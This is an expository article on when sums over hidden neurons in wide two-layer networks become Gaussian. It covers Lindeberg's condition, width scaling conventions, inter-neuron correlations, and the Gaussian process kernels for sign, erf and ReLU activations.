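# The central limit theorem in wide two-layer neural networks: when a sum of hidden neurons is Gaussian

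## The two-layer network, the central limit theorem and what is random

A two-layer neural network is a function that feeds its input x, a list of d numbers, to each of p similar units called hidden neurons and returns a weighted sum of their outputs. When p is large and no neuron dominates, that sum often behaves like a draw from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Theorists therefore often replace the sum in their calculations with a Gaussian variable that has the same mean and covariance. They usually justify this by the central limit theorem, but the textbook form of the theorem covers only some of the cases in which they make the replacement.

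Written out, the network is

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to p.

Neuron i has its own vector w_i of d weights. It multiplies each entry of the input x by the matching weight and adds the products to get its pre-activation w_i·x. It then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to get its activation σ(w_i·x). The network multiplies each activation by an output weight a_i, adds the p results and divides by √p, where p is the width. Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, use the same formula with an extra factor 1/√d inside σ, which keeps the pre-activations of order one; here the weights w_i absorb that factor. Other papers write N, m, K or k for the width.

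Four activation functions come up repeatedly. The sign function returns +1 for a positive pre-activation and −1 for a negative one. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, and the error function, erf, are smooth, S-shaped versions of it, and erf is a rescaled area under the bell curve. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. Sign, tanh and erf are bounded because they stay between −1 and 1, while ReLU is unbounded. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) uses one of each kind, erf(z/√2) and ReLU.

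### The theorem for equal and for unequal terms

The classical central limit theorem applies to independent random variables X_1, X_2, … that have the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance v. Subtracting pμ from the sum of the first p variables and dividing by √(pv) gives a standardized sum. As p grows, the probability that this standardized sum lies between any two given numbers approaches the area under the standard bell curve between them.

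The proof in Zhou's *Lecture 20* (2022) shows why only the mean and variance of X affect the limit. It uses the characteristic function, the average of exp(itX), which determines the distribution of X. If X has mean zero and variance one, this function is close to 1 − t²/2 when t is small. For a sum of p independent copies of X, the characteristic function is a product of p equal factors, and dividing the sum by √p replaces t by t/√p. The product is then roughly (1 − t²/2p)^p, which tends to exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, as p grows. Other features of X affect only a remainder that vanishes in the limit. The oldest example is a sum of fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1. A network with sign activations, output weights all equal to 1 and hidden weights drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero produces exactly this sum at any fixed nonzero input.

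Neurons in most networks do not share one distribution. Their output weights differ, for a start. Nor is a network of width 2,000 usually a network of width 1,000 with more neurons attached, since all of the weights may be new. Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg's version of the theorem allows for both complications. For every p it takes a separate row of independent terms X_1, …, X_p with mean zero, whose variances add up to s_p². Lindeberg's condition, as Bryc states it in *STAT 7032 Probability* (2020), is that for every ε > 0

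(1/s_p²) Σ_i E[X_i² ; |X_i| > ε s_p] → 0 as p → ∞,

where the expectation E counts only those outcomes in which |X_i| exceeds ε s_p. So the share of the total variance that comes from individually large values has to disappear. When it does, the sum divided by s_p becomes standard Gaussian. Lindeberg proved this in 1922, and William Feller proved in 1935 that the condition is also necessary, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lindeberg Feller theorem*; the converse applies to sums in which every single term's share of the variance goes to zero.

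The check is short when the activations and output weights are bounded. Suppose that |σ| ≤ B and |a_i| ≤ A, that the centered terms X_i = a_i σ(w_i·x) − E[a_i σ(w_i·x)] are independent, and that the variance of f, s_p²/p, stays above some v₀ > 0.

1. Every term satisfies |X_i| ≤ 2AB, whereas the threshold ε s_p is at least ε√(p v₀) and grows without limit.
2. Once p exceeds 4A²B²/(ε²v₀), no term can pass the threshold, and the sum in Lindeberg's condition is exactly zero.

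Bryc proves the slightly stronger result that a sum of independent, uniformly bounded terms becomes Gaussian whenever s_p² diverges, however slowly. If s_p² grows more slowly than p, though, f converges to a constant, and the sum must be divided by s_p instead of √p to get a Gaussian limit.

Lindeberg's condition fails if one neuron keeps a fixed share of the variance as the width grows. Splitting one term's variance at the threshold shows that it is at most ε²s_p² plus the part that comes from large values, so the condition forces the largest share of the variance to zero. If the neuron with the fixed share is bounded, the limit is also non-Gaussian. For example, if one sign neuron carries 80% of the variance and many small neurons carry the rest, the standardised output has two humps, near +0.89 and −0.89, at every width. When all other output weights equal 1, the sign neuron needs an output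 weight of about 2√p, which a fixed bound on the output weights excludes.

The neurons don't have to be bounded, and ReLU neurons can be handled too. Lyapunov's condition, which is stronger than Lindeberg's but easier to check, uses a moment slightly higher than the second, and ReLU neurons with Gaussian pre-activations of bounded variance have finite moments of every order. The main danger is rare, enormous values. In Zhou's example, the k-th term is ±1 with total probability 1 − c, ±k with total probability c/k², and zero otherwise, for some c between 0 and 1. Every term has variance 1, but Lindeberg's condition fails because a fraction c of the variance comes from values so rare that only finitely many of them ever occur. The scaled sum converges to a Gaussian with variance 1 − c, so approximating it by a Gaussian with the same variance as the scaled sum would give a curve that is too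 wide.

### Covariance, joint Gaussians and cumulants

The covariance of two random quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. It is zero when they are independent, but zero covariance does not guarantee independence. A covariance matrix lists the covariances of all pairs of entries in a random vector, with the variances on its diagonal.

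A vector is jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of its components is Gaussian, and its means and covariance matrix then determine its whole distribution. This is a stronger condition than each component being Gaussian. For example, let z be a standard Gaussian, and let z′ be either z or −z, depending on a fair coin toss. Both are Gaussian and their covariance is zero, but z + z′ is exactly zero half of the time, so the pair is not jointly Gaussian.

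Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series called cumulants. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, define cumulants as the Taylor coefficients of the logarithm of the average of exp(jX), as a function of j. For a sum of independent variables, that average is a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the variables' cumulants add. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The fourth, for a variable with mean zero, is E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])². For a Gaussian, the logarithm is a quadratic polynomial in j, so every cumulant above the second is zero. Several variables also have mixed cumulants, which are zero when the variables are independent. Beyond second order, mixed cumulants measure dependence that is not in the covariance matrix.

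The excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, and it is the simplest measure of departure from a Gaussian. Heavy tails usually make it positive. For a fair ±1 variable, the logarithm of the moment generating function is ln cosh j = j²/2 − j⁴/12 + …, so the variance is 1 and the fourth cumulant and excess kurtosis are both −2. If a neuron computes erf(z/√2) and its pre-activation z is a standard Gaussian, its activation is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and has an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

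Cumulants also give a second view of the central limit theorem. Adding p independent copies of a centred variable multiplies each cumulant by p, and dividing by √p divides the k-th cumulant by p^(k/2). The variance stays put, while the fourth cumulant shrinks in proportion to 1/p. A thousand independent sign neurons with equal output weights have an excess kurtosis of −0.002. (A value of zero would not prove that a variable is Gaussian, since higher cumulants could still differ.)

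### Three different questions about randomness

The formula for f does not specify what is random, and discussions of wide networks often conflate three questions that each need a separate argument.

In case (a) the weights are random and the input x is fixed. Each draw of the weights gives one function, so random weights define a distribution over functions, as *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) notes. Term i of the sum depends only on a_i and w_i, so the terms are independent if the weights of different neurons are drawn independently. Sharing the input x creates no dependence between them, because x is constant. If the neurons are also identically distributed, the classical theorem applies directly and requires only a finite variance. Radford Neal obtained the Gaussian limit this way in 1996, as *Non-asymptotic approximations of Gaussian neural networks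 via second-order Poincaré inequalities* (2023) recounts. *Wide stochastic networks* (2021) treats neurons that are independent but not identically distributed, and its proof uses a central limit theorem for rows of terms whose distributions can differ.

In case (b), the weights are fixed and the input x is random, so every neuron depends on the same random x. The difference from case (a) is clearest for a network with a single input number (d = 1) and sign activations. Since sign(w_i x) = sign(w_i) sign(x), the output is f(x) = c·sign(x), where c = (1/√p) Σ_i a_i sign(w_i). With x fixed and the weights random, this output is close to Gaussian when the width is large, but with the weights fixed and x random, it takes only the values c and −c at any width.

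If the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians, the covariance between two pre-activations is w_i·w_j. For random weight vectors of length one, this is typically of order 1/√d, so pre-activations become less correlated as the input dimension d grows. Even small covariances can add up, however, because a network of width 1,000 has 499,500 pairs. In their hidden manifold model, Goldt and colleagues study sums of this form, with fixed weights and Gaussian variables whose pairwise covariances are of that order. They derive a jointly Gaussian limit by also assuming that the weights are "balanced", meaning that certain sums of products of weights stay of order one. An argument for case (b) thus needs a condition on the network's particular weights, whereas for case (a) it is enough to specify how the weights were drawn.

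In case (c), training makes the weights a function of the data. The weights and the training inputs are therefore dependent, so neither of the previous arguments applies directly to those inputs. A fresh test input is independent of the weights, as in case (b), but training may have aligned many neurons with one another or with a few special directions. Conditions that hold for typical random weights can then fail.

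Some results on learned weights are proved, while others are conjectured or assumed. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, distinguish weights drawn independently of the training data from weights learned from it, and conjecture that the Gaussian property still holds after learning. Camilli and colleagues say it is uncertain whether this is true when all the weights are learned. They add that it must fail for some combinations of data size and network size, because networks do not always behave like linear models. They prove an equivalence with a linear model in a regime where the width is much larger than the number of training examples.

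Outside such regimes, papers often assume this step explicitly. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) assume that the outputs of several networks with learned weights, all given the same random input, are jointly Gaussian. They say they cannot prove this and support it with simulations. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) treats scaled sums over hidden neurons as Gaussian in a network where each neuron receives a separate part of the input. That architecture removes the shared input that makes case (b) difficult.

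### What the replacement buys

Suppose a "teacher" network labels the data and a "student" network is trained to imitate it. The student's test error is an average over all d components of the input, passed through every neuron of both networks. If the relevant sums are jointly Gaussian, the error becomes an integral over a few variables and depends on the weights only through those variables' means and covariances. Goldt and colleagues use this reduction to calculate trained networks' test errors.

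Suppose that, in a classification task, the teacher's label is the sign of its output and the student's prediction is the sign of its own. If the two outputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, the student errs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. At ρ = 0.9 this is about 14%, whether the networks have a thousand neurons or a million. Without joint Gaussianity, the correlation alone would not determine the error rate.

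The same simplification helps with questions about a network's outputs at different inputs. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out that, for random weights at infinite width, proving the outputs independent only requires showing that their covariances go to zero. At finite width the distribution is only nearly Gaussian, so the proof must control more than the covariances.

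The covariance matrix of the outputs depends on the activation function σ. Helias and colleagues show that when the neurons are independent and identically distributed and the output weights have mean zero, every neuron contributes equally to the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The sum over p neurons then reduces to one average of σ(u)σ(u′) over two jointly Gaussian pre-activations u and u′, which is an integral over two variables at any width.

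## Why the output is divided by the square root of the width

When the neurons are independent, the variance of the output f is the same at every width, because the factor 1/√p exactly offsets the growth of the sum. Correlations between neurons can make the variance change with width, even when each correlation is too small to notice.

### The variance of the sum

Write X_i = a_i σ(w_i·x) for the contribution of neuron i. The variance of f is the average square of the summed deviations X_i − E[X_i], divided by p. Squaring a sum of p deviations gives p² products. In p of these a deviation multiplies itself, and the average is the variance of X_i. The remaining p(p − 1) products involve two different neurons and average to their covariance. Therefore

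Var(f) = (1/p) [ Σ_i Var(X_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(X_i, X_j) ],

where the second sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. The formula holds exactly at any width and needs only finite variances. It applies whether the weights or the inputs are random, as long as every variance and covariance in it refers to the same source of randomness.

If the neurons are independent, the second sum is zero and Var(f) is the average variance of the individual contributions. If the output weights are also fixed and the activations share a variance v, this average is v times the mean of the a_i². In *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2020) therefore fix the length of the output weight vector at √p, so that the mean of the a_i² is 1. Their hidden neurons share no inputs, so the neurons are independent when the inputs are independent.

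### Dividing by 1, √p or p

Suppose that p independent, centred contributions have variance 1 and that their sum is divided by p^γ for some exponent γ. The variance of the result is p/p^(2γ) = p^(1−2γ), which is constant only at γ = 1/2. Smaller exponents let the fluctuations diverge, and larger ones make them vanish:

| Divisor | Standard deviation of the output | At p = 100 | At p = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
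| 1 | √p | 10 | 100 |
| √p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p^(3/4) | p^(−1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| p | 1/√p | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Dividing the output by p^γ gives square-root scaling at γ = 1/2 and mean-field scaling at γ = 1. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, study the whole range between them. They find that, with random initial weights, the output multiplied by p^(γ−1/2) has the same Gaussian limit for every γ in this range. The central limit theorem therefore applies to the untrained network whichever of these divisors is used. The divisor only sets the size of the Gaussian fluctuations, which shrink to zero as p grows if γ > 1/2.

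Under mean-field scaling, the output is an average over neurons, so it converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers. Its deviation from that value is approximately Gaussian and of order 1/√p. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2019) proves that the distribution of the network's weights also has a Gaussian correction of this size during training. The divisor also affects how far the hidden weights move in training, so theorists don't choose it only for its effect on the untrained output.

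### Equal correlations

Now let every contribution have variance 1 and every pair have the same correlation ρ. The formula gives

Var(f) = (1/p) [p + p(p − 1)ρ] = 1 + (p − 1)ρ.

At a width of 10,000, the variance is 1 when ρ = 0, about 2 when ρ = 0.0001, about 101 when ρ = 0.01, and about 1,001 when ρ = 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 therefore makes the standard deviation about ten times as large as it is when ρ = 0, even though most statistical work would treat a correlation that small as negligible.

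The extra variance comes from the shared part of the contributions, as in the model X_i = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Y_i, where Z and all the Y_i are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Each X_i then has variance 1, and each pair has correlation ρ. When the sum is divided by √p, the individual parts largely cancel and leave a term with variance 1 − ρ. The shared part is the same in every neuron, so it adds up to √(pρ) Z, with variance pρ. This term is negligible only if ρ is much smaller than 1/p. If ρ stays fixed while the width grows, the sum must be divided by p to keep its fluctuations of order one, and the limit is then √ρ Z, which need not be Gaussian.

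Equal negative correlations cannot have as large an effect as positive ones. A variance cannot be negative, so ρ must be at least −1/(p − 1), or about −0.0001 at a width of 10,000.

Correlations near 1/p are also hard to find by looking at pairs. An estimate of one correlation from n samples has a random error of about 1/√n, so distinguishing 0.0001 from zero takes on the order of 100 million samples. Comparing the variance of f with the average variance of the individual contributions is much easier. If the variance of f is twice that average, a few hundred samples are enough to detect the difference.

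### Correlations of mixed sign

The pre-activations of random neurons have covariances of order 1/√d, which can be positive or negative. At d = 10,000 their typical size is 0.01, the value that gave a variance of 101 above. The variance is very different if the output weights have independent random signs.

Let each a_i be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let every activation have variance 1, and let c_ij be the covariance between activations i and j. The covariances then contribute

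T = (2/p) Σ_{i<j} a_i a_j c_ij

to Var(f). The size of T follows in three steps.

1. The product a_i a_j is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average of T over the signs is zero.
2. The products belonging to two different pairs of neurons are uncorrelated, even if the pairs have a neuron in common. The variance of T over the signs is therefore (4/p²) Σ_{i<j} c_ij².
3. There are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, and each c_ij² is about 1/d. The variance of T is then about 2/d.

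T therefore has a typical size of √(2/d) at any width. With p = d = 10,000, this is 0.014, so Var(f) usually lies between 0.97 and 1.03.

The calculation uses only the squares of the c_ij, so it works even if all of them are positive. When every c_ij equals ρ, T is ρ[(Σ_i a_i)²/p − 1]. The ratio (Σ_i a_i)²/p is of order one for random signs, but it equals p when all output weights are 1. The argument does require the signs to be independent of the covariances. Training could break this independence by making a_i a_j have the same sign as c_ij for most pairs.

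Helias and colleagues also average over the output weights, which they draw independently with mean zero. The terms for i ≠ j then vanish exactly, because the average of a_i a_j is zero. A single network typically differs from that average by √(2/d).

Much smaller covariances can matter more if they share a sign. Take the activation function σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, which has mean zero and variance 1 when z is a standard Gaussian. If two pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with correlation r, their activations have covariance r², which is never negative. For random weight vectors of length one, r² averages 1/d. With all output weights equal to 1, the covariances add (p − 1)/d to the variance. At p = d = 10,000, the average covariance is only 0.0001, but together the covariances raise the variance from 1 to almost 2. The neurons all depend on the length of the input x, since a longer x tends to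 raise z² in all of them.

Barbier and colleagues obtain this term for general activation functions in the limit where p and d grow in proportion. If the output weights have mean ā and mean square 1, the term multiplies the quadratic component of σ's contribution to the output variance by 1 + (p/d)ā². The extra term disappears when the output weights average to zero. So a typical covariance of 0.01 can change the variance by about one per cent, while one of 0.0001 can double it. The sum of the covariances, weighted by the output weights, has to stay small.

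### Activations with a non-zero mean

The variance formula uses deviations from the mean, so it gives no warning when the mean itself grows. If every activation has mean m, the mean of the output is

E[f] = (m/√p) Σ_i a_i,

which equals m√p when all output weights are 1. Sign, tanh and erf neurons have m = 0 if their pre-activations are symmetric around zero. A ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian pre-activation has m = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. At a width of 10,000, a sum of independent ReLU neurons divided by √p has mean 40 and the same standard deviation of 0.58. Its sign would be positive for practically every input, which makes it useless as a classifier. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has m = 1/2 and gives a mean of 50.

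One remedy is to balance the output weights. In *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019) set half of them to +1 and half to −1 for ReLU neurons, so that the means cancel exactly. For sign neurons they set all output weights to 1. This doesn't restrict what the network can compute, because flipping the signs of a sign neuron's hidden weights has the same effect as flipping the sign of its output weight.

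Random output weights with mean zero usually don't cancel exactly. Their sum is typically of order √p, so dividing by √p leaves an offset of order one that differs from network to network. If the weights are the source of randomness, this offset is part of the variance of f. The limiting variance in Yu and Spiliopoulos is therefore the average of a²σ(w·x)², which contains the mean square of the activation rather than its variance. With output weights of variance 1, the mean square for ReLU is 0.5, including 0.16 from the squared mean.

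The alternative is to subtract the mean. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan subtract a threshold equal to (m/√p) Σ_i a_i from the output. They find that this choice maximises the number of random examples the network can classify when both labels are equally likely. For its main results, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) assumes that σ has mean zero under a standard Gaussian, which amounts to subtracting m from every activation.

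Balanced output weights cancel the shared mean m whatever its value, but subtracting m requires the right value, which depends on the variance of the pre-activations. For ReLU, m is proportional to their standard deviation, and therefore to the length of the input. Suppose all output weights are 1 and the threshold is correct for inputs of one particular length. At a width of 10,000, an input that is 1% longer shifts the output by 0.40, about two thirds of its standard deviation. Shifts of this size are common, because Gaussian inputs with d = 10,000 vary in length by about 0.7%.

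In some calculations the offset does not matter. Barbier and colleagues consider a student that knows the teacher's output weights and receives labels with added Gaussian noise. The teacher's and student's outputs therefore have the same offset. The likelihood depends only on the difference between label and output, so the offset cancels even if it grows like √p.

### Moving the factor into the output weights

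Many papers and most software omit the factor 1/√p, writing the network as f(x) = Σ_i b_i σ(w_i·x), and instead give the output weights b_i a variance proportional to 1/p. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) use this form in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*. They credit the scaling to Neal (1996) and note that it agrees with the most common ways of initialising networks. The two forms are equivalent for a random network, because setting b_i = a_i/√p turns one into the other, and if a_i is Gaussian with variance 1, then b_i is Gaussian with variance 1/p.

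*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) tabulates several conventions for scaling with width. The "standard" convention includes the width in the variance of the weights. The "NTK" convention, named after the neural tangent kernel used to analyse the training of wide networks, multiplies the output by 1/√p instead. The mean-field convention multiplies the NTK output by another 1/√p, for a total factor of 1/p.

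The standard and NTK conventions stop being equivalent once gradient descent starts. Consider one training example with label y, the loss (f − y)²/2 and a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. With the factor in front, the derivative of f with respect to a_i is σ(w_i·x)/√p. A step on the output weights changes f by

−η (f − y) (1/p) Σ_i σ(w_i·x)²,

which stays of order one as the width grows. In the standard convention the derivative with respect to b_i is σ(w_i·x), without the 1/√p, and the factor 1/p disappears from the change in f. At a width of 10,000, the same learning rate moves the output 10,000 times as far.

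Gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate η is too large. If the activations have mean square 1 and only the output weights are trained, the error grows from step to step when η exceeds 2 in the NTK convention, or 2/p in the standard one. At a width of p = 10,000, the standard limit is 0.0002. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) gives the same scaling with width for the largest stable learning rate in deeper networks. Most of its experiments use the NTK convention so that the same learning rate can be used at every width.

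To make the two conventions match, one divides the learning rate of the output weights by p in the standard form. The hidden weights need no such correction. The derivative of f with respect to w_i is b_i σ′(w_i·x) x, where σ′ is the slope of σ, and since b_i = a_i/√p this is the same in both forms. (If a factor 1/√d inside σ also moves into the variance of the hidden weights, their learning rate has to be divided by d.)

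A single learning rate for all layers therefore cannot reproduce the NTK form. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) uses one rate proportional to 1/p for every parameter in the standard convention. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) shows that this effectively leaves the first layer untrained at large width, because that layer's contribution to the change in f shrinks like 1/p. This matters in practice because the software library PyTorch uses the standard convention by default, as *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) points out.

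## Random weights and a fixed input

Random weights with a fixed input are the easiest of the three cases because the neurons are independent at every width. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* approached this case from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible answers, and updates it with data. The obvious prior for a neural network is a distribution over weights, but it is hard to tell which functions such a prior favours. Neal showed in the mid-1990s that the resulting distribution over functions is simple for very wide networks.

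### From one input to a Gaussian process

Suppose the hidden weight vectors w_i are drawn independently from one distribution, and the output weights a_i are drawn independently of each other and of the w_i from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that σ(w·x)² has a finite mean for every input x. The argument then has five steps.

1. Fix an input x. The p terms a_i σ(w_i·x) are then independent and identically distributed, as in case (a) above.
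2. Since a_i is independent of w_i and has mean zero, each term has mean zero and variance E[σ(w·x)²].
3. By the classical central limit theorem, f(x) tends to a Gaussian with that mean and variance.
4. Now take several inputs x_1, …, x_k and any fixed numbers t_1, …, t_k. The weighted sum Σ_j t_j f(x_j) equals (1/√p) Σ_i a_i [Σ_j t_j σ(w_i·x_j)]. This is again a scaled sum of p independent, identically distributed terms with finite variance, so it tends to a Gaussian too.
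5. If every weighted sum of the outputs tends to a Gaussian, the outputs themselves tend to a jointly Gaussian vector. Probabilists call this step the Cramér–Wold device.

A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. Its mean and its covariance function, or kernel, determine it completely. Here the mean is zero. The kernel reduces to a single average, because products of different output weights average to zero and all neurons contribute equally:

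K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)].

This covariance is exact at every width. Only the Gaussian shape needs the limit.

Joint convergence at finitely many inputs is enough for most uses, such as predicting the output at a test point from n training examples. The maximum of f over a region depends on infinitely many inputs at once, so studying it requires a stronger theorem. The result of Matthews and colleagues covers countable sets of inputs, which leaves out properties such as continuity and boundedness. Hanin (2021) proves in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* that f converges as a continuous function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem covers ReLU, tanh and erf, but not sign, because it is discontinuous.

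The output weights affect the limit only through their mean and variance. For the hidden weights, the whole distribution can matter, because K averages over it. For example, with d = 2, sign neurons, and inputs x along the first axis and x′ at 60 degrees to it, Gaussian hidden weights give K = 1/3, as derived below. If each hidden weight is instead independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the sign of w·x is the first weight and the sign of w·x′ is the second, so K = 0. The output is Gaussian in both cases, but the kernels differ.

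Hanin also warns about biases, the constants that most practical networks add to each sum. An output bias with a fixed non-Gaussian distribution is a single term that does not shrink as the width grows, so the output stays non-Gaussian in the limit.

A dominant neuron can prevent the Gaussian limit here too. In *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, Der and Lee give sign neurons the output weights ±1/2, ±1/4, ±1/8 and so on, with random signs and no further scaling. The first neuron contributes three quarters of the output's limiting variance. The random signs act like the digits of a random binary number, so the output at any input tends to a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

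### The kernel for sign, erf and ReLU neurons

For sign neurons the kernel needs only a little geometry. Let the hidden weights be independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, so that w has no preferred direction, and let θ be the angle between x and x′. The product sign(w·x) sign(w·x′) is −1 if the plane perpendicular to w separates the two inputs, and +1 otherwise. Within the two-dimensional plane that contains x and x′, the separating plane appears as a line through the origin with a uniformly random direction. It falls between the inputs with probability θ/π. Therefore

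K(x, x′) = (1 − θ/π) − θ/π = 1 − 2θ/π = (2/π) arcsin(cos θ),

where the last step uses arcsin(cos θ) = π/2 − θ. Inputs at 60 degrees have θ = π/3 and K = 1/3. Inputs at right angles have uncorrelated outputs, and opposite inputs have exactly opposite outputs.

Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived the corresponding formula for neurons that compute erf(w·x). If the hidden weights have variance s² and there are no biases, it reads

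K(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin( 2s² x·x′ / √((1 + 2s²|x|²)(1 + 2s²|x′|²)) ).

For very long inputs the two ones under the root become negligible, the fraction tends to cos θ, and the sign kernel returns. This makes sense, since a large pre-activation pushes erf to +1 or −1. For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian hidden weights, the formula is

K(x, x′) = |x||x′| [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π),

which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul worked out in 2009. Dividing each kernel by the standard deviations of the two outputs gives their correlation. For inputs of length one and standard Gaussian hidden weights, the correlations are:

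| Angle between inputs | Sign | erf(z/√2) | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 180° | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A ReLU network's outputs at two inputs are correlated even when the inputs are at right angles, because ReLU activations have a positive mean and each neuron's output weight multiplies that mean at both inputs.

The kernel also determines how rough the random functions are. With sign neurons, the average squared difference between f(x) and f(x′) is 2 − 2K = 4θ/π, which for nearby inputs is proportional to the distance between them. Brownian motion, the erratic path of a particle in a fluid, has the same property. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, contrasts this with smooth activation functions, for which the correlation falls off with the square of the distance and the random functions are also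 smooth.

Once the kernel is known, Bayesian prediction can be done without a network. Suppose a sign network's output at x is 1.5, and x′ lies at 60 degrees to x. The outputs at the two points have correlation 1/3, so the rules for jointly Gaussian variables give f(x′) a mean of 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 and a variance of 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. With n training examples, the same calculation requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. Williams noted that, paradoxically, an infinite network can be easier to compute with than a finite one.

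### Several outputs that share a hidden layer

Suppose the network has a second output, g(x) = (1/√p) Σ_i b_i σ(w_i·x), whose output weights b_i are independent of the a_i. The two outputs are uncorrelated at every width because E[a_i b_j] = 0, but they are still dependent because they use the same activations.

The dependence is easiest to see when the output weights are Gaussian. With the hidden weights held fixed, f(x) and g(x) are weighted sums of independent Gaussians. They are therefore exactly Gaussian and independent of each other, and both have variance

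Q = (1/p) Σ_i σ(w_i·x)².

When the hidden weights make Q large, both outputs are likely to be far from zero. For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian pre-activations, σ² has mean 1/2 and variance 5/4. The covariance between f² and g² is the variance of Q, which is 1.25/p, and their correlation is 2.5/(p + 7.5), or 14% at a width of 10 and 0.25% at a width of 1,000. As the width grows, Q converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers, and the outputs become independent.

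Sign neurons are an exception because their squared activations always equal 1. Q is therefore exactly 1, and the two outputs at a single input are independent Gaussians at any width. With two inputs, the conditional covariance between f(x) and f(x′) still depends on the hidden weights. When the inputs are 60 degrees apart, this covariance averages 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.94/√p across draws of those weights.

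Q settles down because it averages over many neurons. Other shared quantities may not. Williams considers output weights whose common variance is itself random, which is a natural choice when the right variance is unknown. All neurons then share one random factor that no increase in width averages away. The output is a Gaussian multiplied by that factor, and its distribution keeps heavier tails than a Gaussian in the limit. (If the variance has an inverse gamma distribution and the other weights are held fixed in distribution, the output weights jointly follow a multivariate t distribution.)

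### Deeper networks

The same problem arises in networks with more than one hidden layer. Each neuron in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the first layer's activations, so these neurons all depend on the same activations. At finite width, the terms of the final sum are therefore not independent, and the standard central limit theorem does not apply to them directly.

Hanin's proof deals with this by conditioning on one layer at a time:

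1. Hold the last hidden layer fixed. If the output weights are Gaussian, the outputs at any set of inputs are exactly jointly Gaussian. If the output weights have another distribution with mean zero and finite moments, the central limit theorem makes them approximately so.
2. The covariance of this Gaussian is (1/p) Σ_i σ(z_i(x)) σ(z_i(x′)), where z_i is the pre-activation of neuron i in the last hidden layer. It is random, because the earlier weights are.
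3. The z_i are dependent, but only through the layer below. Hanin shows that this dependence is weak enough for the average in step 2 to converge to a fixed number.
4. A Gaussian whose random covariance converges to a fixed matrix converges to a Gaussian with that matrix as its covariance.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width p, the variance of Q divided by its squared mean is 5/p, which measures how fast the covariance converges as the width grows. A second hidden layer of the same width adds its own fluctuations, which raises the ratio to about 10/p. At a width of 100, the conditional variance of the output therefore has a standard deviation of about 22% of its mean with one hidden layer and 32% with two. This is consistent with the simulations of Matthews and colleagues, in which deeper networks of the same width were further from their limiting Gaussian process.

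In the infinite-width limit, if the pre-activations at one layer have covariance K (the layer's kernel), the covariance at the next layer is the average of σ(u)σ(u′) over jointly Gaussian u and u′ with covariance K, apart from constants for the variances of the weights and biases. For ReLU neurons without biases and two inputs 60 degrees apart, the correlation between pre-activations is 0.50 in the first layer, 0.61 after one hidden layer and 0.68 after two. The outputs of random deep ReLU networks therefore tend to be more correlated across different inputs than those of shallow ones.

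Applying this recursion repeatedly does not yet give a proof, because at finite width the pre-activations entering a later layer are only nearly Gaussian, and the errors could build up if the layers grow at different rates. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues earlier avoided this problem by letting one layer become infinitely wide before the next. Matthews and colleagues let all layers grow together, at any relative rates, using a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution does not depend on their order. They assume Gaussian weights and a continuous activation function that grows no faster than linearly. Hanin allows other weight distributions and polynomial growth.

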